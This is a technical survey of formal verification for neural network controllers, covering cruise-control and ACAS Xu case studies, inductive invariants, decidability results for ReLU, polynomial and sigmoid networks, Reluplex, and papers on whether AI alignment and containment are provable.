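# Provable safety of neural network controllers: decidable classes, assertions and the cost of writing them

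## Learned controllers and what it means to prove one safe

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system, or sensor data about it, and outputs a control action, such as an acceleration for a car, an advisory to climb for an aircraft, or an infusion rate for a drug pump. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For controllers, the requirement is most often a safety property, a statement that the system never reaches a specified bad state, such as a collision. Engineers like neural networks because training can tune them for aims that are hard to write as rules, such as passenger comfort and energy use. But reading a network's trained parameters, unlike reading a hand-written rule, reveals almost nothing about how the controller behaves across all states.

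### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the car ahead, is a standard test problem in this field. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, study a simple version with one lane and a front car at constant speed. The rear car's controller takes the gap d and the closing speed c as inputs and outputs an acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes.

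The network computes a from d and c in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to each result:

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Here z₀ holds the inputs d and c, and the last layer omits the ReLU so that the output can be negative. Each entry of zᵢ is one neuron. Training sets the weights and biases. Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and another with four, giving roughly 4,400 and 12,700 weights and biases. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the output is a linear formula in d and c plus a constant.

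The plant is the physical system under control, and in a proof equations stand in for it. For the two cars they are ḋ = −c and ċ = a, where the dot means rate of change. The controller acts at least every T seconds, and the acceleration stays fixed in between, so after a full interval

c′ = c + aT and d′ = d − cT − aT²/2

With T = 0.1 s, a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and an output of −5 m/s², the next closing speed is 9.5 m/s and the next gap is 19.025 m. The network then takes these values as input. Controller and plant together form the closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. An open-loop analysis covers only the network's outputs for given inputs and leaves out the plant. The closed loop is harder to analyse, in part because any overestimate of the possible outputs at one step feeds into the inputs of the next and grows with time (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network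 Verification in Control*).

### Testing and proof

A tester picks starting states, runs a simulator and counts crashes. Gap and closing speed vary continuously, so any finite number of runs leaves almost every state untried. Teuber and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that steers a simulated airship past obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash. Their verifier then found potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the input space. The simulator drew gusts uniformly at random, which rarely produced the sequences that expose the fault.

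Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found the same on a simulated highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. One of their networks, with two layers of 16 neurons, had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a front car that brakes hard, but the verifier returned 11,059 regions of states in which the network's action violates the safety condition. Simulations from representative states of those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a hard-braking front car and 4,852 in the simulator's ordinary traffic. Violating the condition does not always lead to a crash, because the condition allows for the worst the front car could do, which is rare in ordinary traffic.

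A proof can cover a continuum of states because it works on formulas, case by case. Prebet and colleagues introduce the idea with a deliberately crude model of a car. The car is at position p > 0 on a line, and its controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep p positive. Suppose that the controller acts once a second and that its network has a single neuron, v = −ReLU(p − 1). One second later the car is at p − ReLU(p − 1). If p is at most 1, the neuron outputs zero and the car stays where it is. If p is greater than 1, the car moves to exactly 1. Both results are positive, and at constant velocity the car stays between its old and new positions, so these two cases prove that p remains positive from every starting position p > 0.

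If one weight changes from 1 to 2, the controller becomes v = −ReLU(2p − 1). For p above ½, the car then moves to 1 − p, which is zero or less when p ≥ 1. Every state with p ≥ 1 is therefore a counterexample, meaning an input or starting state for which the property fails. Tests that start the car between 0 and 0.9 would all pass.

Each neuron's output is either zero or positive, so the smaller cruise-control network, which has 128 neurons, has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of such networks, differ in how they avoid checking every combination. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class.

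Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and Everett allows them to answer "unsure" as well as yes or no. Suppose a network outputs the difference of two identical neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below ½. This wastes effort, but an unsound procedure can mislead by declaring an unsafe network safe. Teuber and colleagues tried to prove safety over unlimited time with the tool that *NNV* (2020) introduced, which accepts only linear constraints. They had to trim the curved set of safe starting states to fit, which removed states at its edge. Under one choice of settings, the check then "verified" a network for which they already had concrete counterexamples.

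### Assertions

The proofs need more than a network and a plant. Someone must also supply assertions, formulas that have to hold at given points of a program's run. The idea is almost as old as the stored-program computer. In June 1949 Alan Turing proposed, in a passage that the course text *Software Specification* reproduces, that the programmer supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually" and which together imply that the whole program is correct. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this systematic by attaching a proposition to every connection in a program's flow of control, to hold whenever the run passes that connection. Two years later Tony Hoare gave the approach the form that most textbooks use, the triple

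{P} C {Q}

The triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For the crude car, the triple {p > 0 and p + v > 0} drive for one second {p > 0} is true.

Loops also need a loop invariant, because nobody can write a separate assertion for every pass. A loop invariant is an assertion *I* that each pass preserves, so if *I* holds before the loop body runs, it also holds after. One proof about a single pass then covers any number of passes. A control loop needs an invariant because it senses, computes and acts repeatedly for as long as the car drives.

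### Inductive invariants with a network in the loop

For a closed loop the loop invariant becomes an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states, excludes the bad ones and has no exit in one step. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the three conditions as follows, with s for the current state and s′ for the next:

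1. Init(s) ⇒ I(s)
2. I(s) ∧ Next(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′)
3. I(s) ⇒ Safe(s)

By the first two conditions every reachable state satisfies I, and by the last every such state is safe.

The safety property itself is seldom a usable invariant I. For example, "the gap is positive" holds for a car one metre behind another and closing at 30 m/s, but no brakes could prevent a collision. A usable invariant for car following must also require that the gap exceed the distance needed for full braking. Finding such a stronger condition takes knowledge of the plant and is much of the human work.

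Putting a network f into the loop body leaves conditions 1 and 3 as they were, since neither mentions the controller. In condition 2 the step splits into the network's computation and the plant's response:

I(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

The short equation a = f(s) stands for all the layer equations at once. Zhou and Tripakis explain why this formula defeats existing tools. SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it can be satisfied, choke on the size of the network part. Network verifiers have no means of handling the plant part, which may allow several next states for one action. Their remedy is an intermediate assertion B, the bridge, that cuts the formula in two:

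I(s) ∧ a = f(s) ⇒ B(s, a)

B(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

A network verifier checks the upper formula, and an SMT solver checks the lower one. The bridge has to mention both the state and the action. In their example, a counter should run from 0 to 3 and start again, and a network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. The assertion "the output is −1 or 1" is true but too weak, because it permits −1 at state 3, which takes the counter to 4. The assertion "−1 at states 0 to 2, and 1 at state 3" suffices. Their algorithm finds bridges automatically. It starts with the whole invariant as one region, bounds the network's output there, and splits the region whenever the plant check is inconclusive. It still requires a candidate for I as input.

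Teuber and colleagues have people write the bridge as well, as a control envelope, a rule that lists all actions proven safe in each state and lets the controller choose among them. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves once that every controller inside the envelope is safe for the given plant. Engineers then have to check that the network stays inside the envelope: for all s, I(s) ⇒ B(s, f(s)). This check is open-loop, but passing it proves the closed loop safe. For the crude car, the condition is p > 0 ⇒ p + f(p) > 0, the same inequality that the two cases above decided. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only this check.

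### Kinds of property

"Safe" can refer to several claims. In the table, x is an input to the network, s₀ a starting state, sₖ the state after k steps and s(t) the state at time t.

| Property | Formula | Plant involved |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop input-output | ∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y | no |
| Local robustness | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | no |
| Bounded-time reach-avoid | ∀s₀ ∈ S₀: (∃k ≤ K: sₖ ∈ G) ∧ (∀k ≤ K: sₖ ∉ U) | yes |
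| Unlimited-time safety | ∀s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀t ≥ 0: s(t) ∉ U | yes |
| Stability | ∀s₀ ∈ D: s(t) → sₑ as t → ∞ | yes |

An open-loop input-output property for the cruise controller might require the output to be negative whenever the gap is below 10 m and the closing speed is above 5 m/s. Local robustness concerns the inputs near a single input x₀. A network that picks among labels or advisories is locally robust at x₀ if it makes the same choice for all of these inputs. This limits the effect of sensor noise but does not guarantee safety, because a controller that always accelerates is perfectly robust.

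A bounded-time reach-avoid property requires the system to reach a goal set G within K steps without entering the unsafe set U. Many analyses prove only that the system avoids U for those K steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the usual method, which unrolls the loop and analyses the successive runs of the network together with the physics. In a typical result, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) shows that a small cruise-control network keeps the gap above the required distance for the first five seconds when the front car brakes at 2 m/s². The result does not cover later times. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Safety for a trip of any length is an unlimited-time property, and proving it takes an argument such as an inductive invariant.

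Stability means that the system settles at a target state sₑ, for instance that the rear car settles at its desired gap. Strictly, it also requires that a car that starts near sₑ stays near it. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory.

### What the plant model and the formula leave out

Every property depends on a formula that people wrote, and closed-loop properties also depend on a plant model that people chose. Even "no collision" is defined differently across the car-following studies. Teuber and colleagues require a positive gap, Prebet and colleagues require a distance of at least one car length between two points, and *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* requires a distance above a prescribed safe threshold. None of these formulas requires the car to move forward, so a controller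 that brakes at every step would satisfy them.

The plant models differ more. In Teuber and colleagues' model the front car never changes speed, while in Prebet and colleagues' model it may brake or accelerate at any moment within fixed limits. *OVERT* (2021) uses six state variables, adds a friction term that grows with the square of speed, and delays the effect of the commanded acceleration. Such choices affect whether a controller is found safe. The cruise-control network in *NNV* was trained on a linear plant model and worked well there, but its safety fell markedly when the plant was nonlinear.

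Prebet and colleagues found a cruder mismatch between the specification of their highway problem and the simulator. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. A proof for the specification did not apply to networks trained in that configuration, so the researchers had to train new ones. The simulator can also be wrong. In 221 of their simulated crashes, the car still crashed when they made it brake fully, contrary to the proof. The simulation's coarse time step caused these spurious crashes, which disappeared with a finer step. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by researchers in verification and robotics, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the field's open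 challenges.

### Three questions for every proof

Whether a controller is safe is decidable for a given class of networks, plants and properties if one algorithm always halts with the right yes or no for every case in that class. By Rice's theorem, no such algorithm exists for programs in general, so every positive result depends on a restriction.

Both methods need someone to supply the assertions. Zhou and Tripakis start from a given candidate invariant, and Teuber and colleagues can take envelopes from the control literature, where specialists have already worked them out for some systems. A new plant may have neither a candidate invariant nor a published envelope.

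How large a network can be verified depends on the method and the property. When Zhou and Tripakis checked the inductive step in one piece, every network with more than two layers of 56 neurons exceeded their one-hour limit; with the bridge, they handled two layers of 1,024 in seconds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (2023) replaces a cruise-control network of five layers of 20 neurons with one of two layers of 5, and guarantees a bound on the difference between the two. Teuber and colleagues note that local robustness verifiers sometimes reach hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny fractions of the input space. Their own largest network, which they analysed over its full input range, had 270 ReLUs.

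## Which networks and control loops a decision procedure can settle

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what general verifiers can do. It states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input and the inputs on which it runs forever. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

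The proof shows that a decision procedure for any such property would also decide whether a given program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm could recognise the programs that square numbers. Then we could find out whether program A stops on input i by writing a program T that runs A on i, discards the result, and returns the square of its own input. T squares numbers if and only if A stops on i, so applying the algorithm to T would tell us whether A stops. The same construction works for every other non-trivial property of behaviour.

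The theorem still allows many questions to be decided. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, remain decidable, and so does any question about one particular program, as in the two-case proof for the crude car above. The theorem also allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unsure". It does not apply to restricted classes of programs in which T cannot be written. A feed-forward network, in which data pass once from the first layer to the last, performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so it cannot run an arbitrary program A. Whether its properties are decidable depends on the arithmetic its activation function uses.

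### Networks made of linear pieces

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. For a given pattern, the network's output is a linear formula in its inputs. Each neuron also adds one linear inequality, since its weighted sum must be at least zero if it is on and at most zero if it is off.

The cruise controller must brake when the gap is short and the closing speed is high. A counterexample to this rule under one pattern is a pair (d, c) that satisfies all the neurons' inequalities together with d < 10, c > 5 and a ≥ 0. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, finds such a pair or shows that none exists in polynomial time. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them all always ends with the right answer.

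*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) derives the same result in a more general form. It translates ReLU networks with rational weights into linear real arithmetic, the logic built from linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It proves this logic decidable by building automata that read the binary digits of real numbers. The result covers local robustness, the equivalence of two networks, and questions that mix quantifiers, such as whether for every output there is an input that produces it.

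Most verification questions ask whether a counterexample exists, so they need only the quantifier "there exists". In this form the problem is in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time given a short certificate. Here the certificate is an activation pattern, and checking it takes one linear program. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem.

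To prove this, Bollig turns the problem 3SAT into a question about networks. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 for every other choice. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the values of its k clauses, and the sum reaches k only if all clauses are true. Network inputs can be any real numbers, however, so further neurons compute, for each input,

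ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The network can output k together with a zero for every input exactly when the clauses have a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3SAT.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Verifying networks without ReLUs takes polynomial time, and practical algorithms such as Reluplex avoid checking most of the patterns on many real networks. Exact real-number arithmetic is also a simplification. For quantized networks, which store numbers with few bits, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that verification against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

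### Polynomials and Tarski's procedure

Networks whose activation function is x², or any other nonlinear piecewise polynomial, multiply variables with each other, which linear arithmetic does not allow. Assertions can also multiply variables. A car that closes on another at speed c and brakes at B needs a distance of c²/(2B), so an invariant for car following contains a square even if the network is piecewise linear.

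Alfred Tarski showed that real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and order is decidable. His method removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. When every variable is quantified, removing all the quantifiers leaves only numbers to compare. A piecewise polynomial network can be written as a formula in this language, so polynomial properties of such networks are decidable.

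The computation takes far longer than for linear pieces. The running time of Tarski's algorithm grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Later algorithms reduced this to doubly exponential time, which still grows like 2^(2ⁿ), a function that equals 256 at n = 3 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6.

The result also depends on the variables being real numbers. The same language over the whole numbers is undecidable, a consequence of Gödel's work.

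### Sigmoid and tanh

Many networks use smooth activation functions, especially the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and the closely related tanh. A verifier can rewrite y = σ(x) as y(1 + eˣ) = eˣ, but this equation requires real arithmetic with the exponential function added. Tarski asked whether this larger theory is decidable, and the question has been open since the 1950s. If it is decidable, so is verification of sigmoid and tanh networks.

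Isac and colleagues prove a converse. They show that a decision procedure for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), would settle Tarski's question. Their proof has to express exponentials and products through networks and linear constraints alone, and it starts from an identity for x between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

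Inverse functions need no additional constructs, because a query can fix a neuron's output and solve for its input. NLReLU computes ln(1 + x), so NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x for x ≥ 1. The identity ln(ab) = ln a + ln b then gives products of positive numbers, and inverting the logarithm gives exponentials.

A network query only tests whether some values exist, while formulas in Tarski's problem can mix "there exists" and "for all" freely. Isac and colleagues close this remaining gap with a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie about the restricted function exp(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite every formula with this function so that it uses only "there exists", and a decision procedure for the rewritten formulas would yield one for formulas with the full exponential.

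The equivalence holds for networks that may include NLReLU, which is rare in practice. Isac and colleagues leave the converse for sigmoid and tanh alone to future work. A decision procedure for those networks might therefore exist even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability under mild assumptions on the weights.

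Allowing a small error tolerance removes the obstacle. Suppose the network's output measures how badly a safety condition fails, so that the system is unsafe if the output can reach 0. With a tolerance ε, a verifier may treat an output of −ε as 0. This version of the problem is NP-complete for activation functions of limited slope, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. A proof that the output stays below −ε still proves the system safe. False alarms can occur only when the largest output lies between −ε and 0, so an engineer who designs with a margin wider than ε will get no false alarms.

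Isac and colleagues also show that this form can express every quantifier-free specification built from linear inequalities. For example, "y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0" holds exactly when the extra output −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) is at least 0. The number of added neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the specification. *Verisig* similarly relaxes the problem, making it decidable by loosening all constraints by a rational number δ.

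### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and carries a vector of hidden values from one item to the next. If the sequence has a fixed length, copies of the network laid end to end form a feed-forward network, and the results above apply. Bollig proves that without a limit on length, it is undecidable whether a network with ReLU hidden neurons and a sigmoid output gives any sequence a score of at least ½.

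The proof reduces Post's correspondence problem to this one. In Post's problem, each tile has one binary word on top and another below, and the question is whether some row of tiles, repeats allowed, spells the same string on both lines. A hidden value can store a binary string as a fraction, because appending a digit means halving the fraction and adding 0 or ½. The construction uses automata with random transitions as an intermediate step. It tracks one fraction per line and makes the score reach ½ only if the two fractions are equal. This requires hidden values of unlimited precision. If the hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many hidden states and the network problem is decidable.

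Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, combine the items of a sequence by attention, which multiplies values and normalises the results with exponentials. For inputs of fixed length, these operations can be expressed in real arithmetic with the exponential function, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would make their verification decidable. There is little theory yet for inputs of any length. Bollig notes that little research has addressed the verification of transformers, and his chapter on them mainly lists questions for future work.

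### The loop over unlimited time

A closed loop also feeds results back, even if its network is feed-forward. Over a fixed number of steps, the loop unrolls into one large formula. If the cruise controller acts exactly every 0.1 s, the equations for the next gap and closing speed are linear in d, c and a. Five seconds of driving then require 50 copies of the 128-neuron network, or 6,400 neurons, and questions about the gap at the sampling times are decidable. This approach fails over unlimited time because recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag proved.

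A Turing machine has finitely many internal states, a tape of unlimited length and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The parts of the tape on either side of the head behave like two stacks, each with its top next to the head. One number between 0 and 1 can hold a whole stack of binary digits b₁, b₂, …, with b₁ on top:

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + …

Let clip(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which cuts x off below 0 and above 1. The stack operations are then piecewise linear:

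- read the top digit: b = clip(4s − 2)
- remove it: s′ = 4s − (2b + 1)
- put a digit b on top: s′ = s/4 + (2b + 1)/4

For instance, the stack with 1 on top of 0 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top digit gives clip(1.25) = 1, and removing it leaves 1/4, the code for a single 0. The value clip(4s) is 0 when the stack is empty (s = 0) and 1 otherwise.

Additional neurons with values 0 and 1 record the machine's internal state. To apply a rule only in the right state, the network uses ReLU(x + q − 1), which, for any x between 0 and 1, equals x if q is 1 and 0 if q is 0. So one pass through a fixed ReLU network can carry out one step of the machine.

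Suppose the plant stores the network's output as the next state, s′ = a, and a state is bad if the "halted" neuron is 1. This closed loop is then safe for unlimited time if and only if the Turing machine never halts. So no algorithm can decide unlimited-time safety for all ReLU networks, even with linear plants, a single known starting state and state variables that stay between 0 and 1.

The construction relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A controller on a real computer has finitely many states, so its safety is decidable in principle, but even two 64-bit state variables have 2¹²⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one.

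### What a supplied invariant changes

Given a candidate invariant I, the number of steps no longer matters, because Zhou and Tripakis's three conditions concern only the starting states, a single step and the bad states. If the network is piecewise polynomial, polynomials define the plant's discrete steps, and polynomial formulas describe I, the starting states and the bad states, then the three conditions form one sentence of real arithmetic. Tarski's procedure can decide whether that sentence is true.

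A "no" rules out only the candidate invariant I. The system may still be safe, because another invariant might work. An engineer can also leave part of the invariant open, for example by proposing d > αc² + βc + γ with unknown coefficients. The claim that some coefficients satisfy the three conditions is again a sentence of real arithmetic, so it can be decided in doubly exponential time.

Some safe systems have no invariant that a formula of real arithmetic can express. Suppose every safe loop of the Turing-machine kind had one. A computer could then run two searches side by side, one simulating the loop until it reached a bad state and the other trying every formula in order of length until one met the three conditions. One search would always succeed, so unlimited-time safety would be decidable, which it is not. The set of reachable states of a safe loop is always an invariant, but it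 can consist of infinitely many separate points, and in one variable a formula of real arithmetic can describe only finitely many points and intervals.

Proving a continuous-time plant safe requires a further argument, because the state must also stay safe between control actions. This is easy for the two cars, since the gap is a polynomial in time when acceleration is constant. Friction proportional to speed introduces exponentials into the solution, and oscillating systems introduce sines. Isac and colleagues note that real arithmetic with the exponential and sine functions and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable. Many differential equations also have no closed-form solution.

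A proof can often avoid solving the differential equation by working with rates of change. For the plant ẋ = −x, the quantity x² changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is never positive, so if x² ≤ 1 holds at the start, it always holds. The solution contains an exponential, but the proof uses only polynomials. Teuber and colleagues carry out this part in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. The remaining question concerns only the network and is decidable for piecewise polynomial networks. The reduction also works for sigmoid networks, but the resulting question may not be decidable.

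### Building only from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose a similar restriction for AI systems in general. They assume a judge, a computable function that returns true if an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They therefore advise developers to build systems only by combining a finite set of models and operations proven to have the desired property, and to make every system halt within a limited number of steps.

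If a model always halts and its input has L bits, running it on all 2ᴸ inputs decides whether the judge approves every output. Melo and colleagues concede that this is intractable. A controller with two 32-bit inputs would take 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 585 years at a billion runs per second. They suggest going through the network's linear regions instead, which amounts to checking activation patterns.

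They also claim that decidable halting makes the other non-trivial properties of a system decidable, which is too strong. Consider a program that reads a whole number n, runs some Turing machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would require solving the halting problem. Their argument depends on the set of inputs being finite as well as on halting.

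Loops cause the same problem for language models as for controllers. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that halts after each reply can become part of an agent that never halts, and that a procedure that judges single replies doesn't cover the agent. They propose a counter or an internal parameter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. For a controller, this replaces safety for unlimited time with safety for a limited time, and it helps only if the final state is itself safe, as when a car is parked. An inductive invariant guarantees safety without requiring the system to stop.

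Building from proven parts also requires the property to be closed under composition, meaning that any combination of parts with the property also has it. Halting is closed under running one program after another but not under unlimited repetition. Whether safety is preserved depends on how the parts are combined. Suppose two controllers for the crude car both set v = −0.6p. Each alone moves the car from p to 0.4p, which is positive. Adding the two outputs moves the car to −0.2p, which violates the property, whereas averaging the outputs preserves it. Each part therefore needs an assertion that fits the operation used to combine the parts. For example, if two programs each preserve an invariant I, then running them in sequence or repeating them any number of times also preserves I.

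Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to filter outputs. The system runs the judge on each output and, if the judge rejects it, returns a fallback output that the judge accepts. The result satisfies J by construction, provided that the model and the judge both halt and every input has an acceptable output. In car following, a control envelope can serve as the judge and full braking as the fallback, since Teuber and colleagues' envelope always permits full braking.

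Nobody has a comparable formula for "aligned", meaning in accordance with human intentions and values. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty of the filter is defining the judge, and that halting does not guarantee alignment. Their worked example is a cat classifier whose output they clip to between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. The clipping proves only that the output lies in that range, not that the picture shows a cat.

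### The containment argument

Alfonseca and co-authors drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge restates their argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The argument uses the same construction as the proof of Rice's theorem. A program runs a second program and then performs an unsafe action, which it reaches only if the second program halts, so a general test for unsafe actions would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and co-authors add that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs, which is impossible.

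CSER accepts Rice's theorem but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas developers want to know about the particular program they are about to deploy. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can also design an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines.

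The objection refutes the claim that proof is impossible. For example, an engineer designing a network controller can choose a class of network and a plant model that make the one-step question decidable. But CSER shows only that a proof is possible in principle. It acknowledges that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and that their unintended consequences are a serious source of risk.

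In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues' restriction to finite, halting machines makes safety decidable only for one fixed machine at a time. He argues that no algorithm can determine in general, from a system's current proof of safety, whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself.

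This rules out a forecast for arbitrary modifications, but developers can require a new proof before each change takes effect. Gumbau Mezquita says such safeguards sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. A cruise controller loses little generality, because a retrained ReLU network is still a ReLU network and the same decidable check applies.

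## Input and output properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Much of the research on verifying ReLU networks began with 45 small networks that advise an aircraft when to turn. They are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is a family of systems under development to prevent mid-air collisions.

According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the developers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, and the networks together take less than 3 MB.

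The system reads seven quantities about its own aircraft, called the ownship, and a nearby intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them, up to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles)
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own, the ownship's speed, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s
- v_int, the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 ft/s
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
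- the previous advisory

The designers limited τ to nine values. With five possible previous advisories, this gives 9 × 5 = 45 combinations and one network for each. Every network reads the other five quantities and outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score wins. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. (VCAS, a related vertical system, advises on climbing and descending instead.)

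Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The first layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, the next five have 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases each, and the output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases. The total is 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305 parameters.

### One property written out

Katz and colleagues published ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its precondition is a box of inputs, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

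1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π

980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200

960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The postcondition is that COC does not have the lowest score, so the network must advise some turn:

y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

The input box has ten bounds. Three are the ends of the operating range, and a person had to choose the other seven. The output condition is four comparisons joined by "or", with no constants. A verifier looks for a counterexample, so it negates this condition and checks whether y_COC can be less than or equal to all four other scores at once. The whole query is 14 linear inequalities plus the network's equations.

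Writing even this short assertion required knowledge of the system. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on compressing the table into networks. The box fills only about one forty-millionth of the network's input range. Property φ₇, which forbids strong turns when the loss of vertical separation is still far off, covers the full range.

### How Reluplex searches

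Reluplex is an SMT solver that extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. Some variables are free to change, and linear equations define the rest in terms of them. If a free variable is outside its bounds, the algorithm moves it back inside and recalculates the dependent variables. If a dependent variable is outside its bounds, the algorithm first makes it free by a pivot, which swaps it with a free variable in its equation that can move in the required direction without leaving its bounds. If there is no such free variable, the inequalities have no solution.

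Reluplex represents each neuron by a pair of variables, the weighted sum p that enters the ReLU and the output p⁺ that leaves it. During the search it lets the trial values violate p⁺ = ReLU(p), and it repairs the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two neurons:

p = x, q = −x, y = p⁺ + q⁺

They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. The search goes as follows:

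1. All variables start at 0. This is too low for y, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. The equation y = p⁺ + q⁺ now fails, so Reluplex raises p⁺ to 0.5.
3. The pair p = 0, p⁺ = 0.5 violates the ReLU, so Reluplex raises p to 0.5.
4. The equation p = x requires x = 0.5, and q = −x then requires q = −0.5.
5. Since ReLU(−0.5) = 0, the second pair is already correct, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

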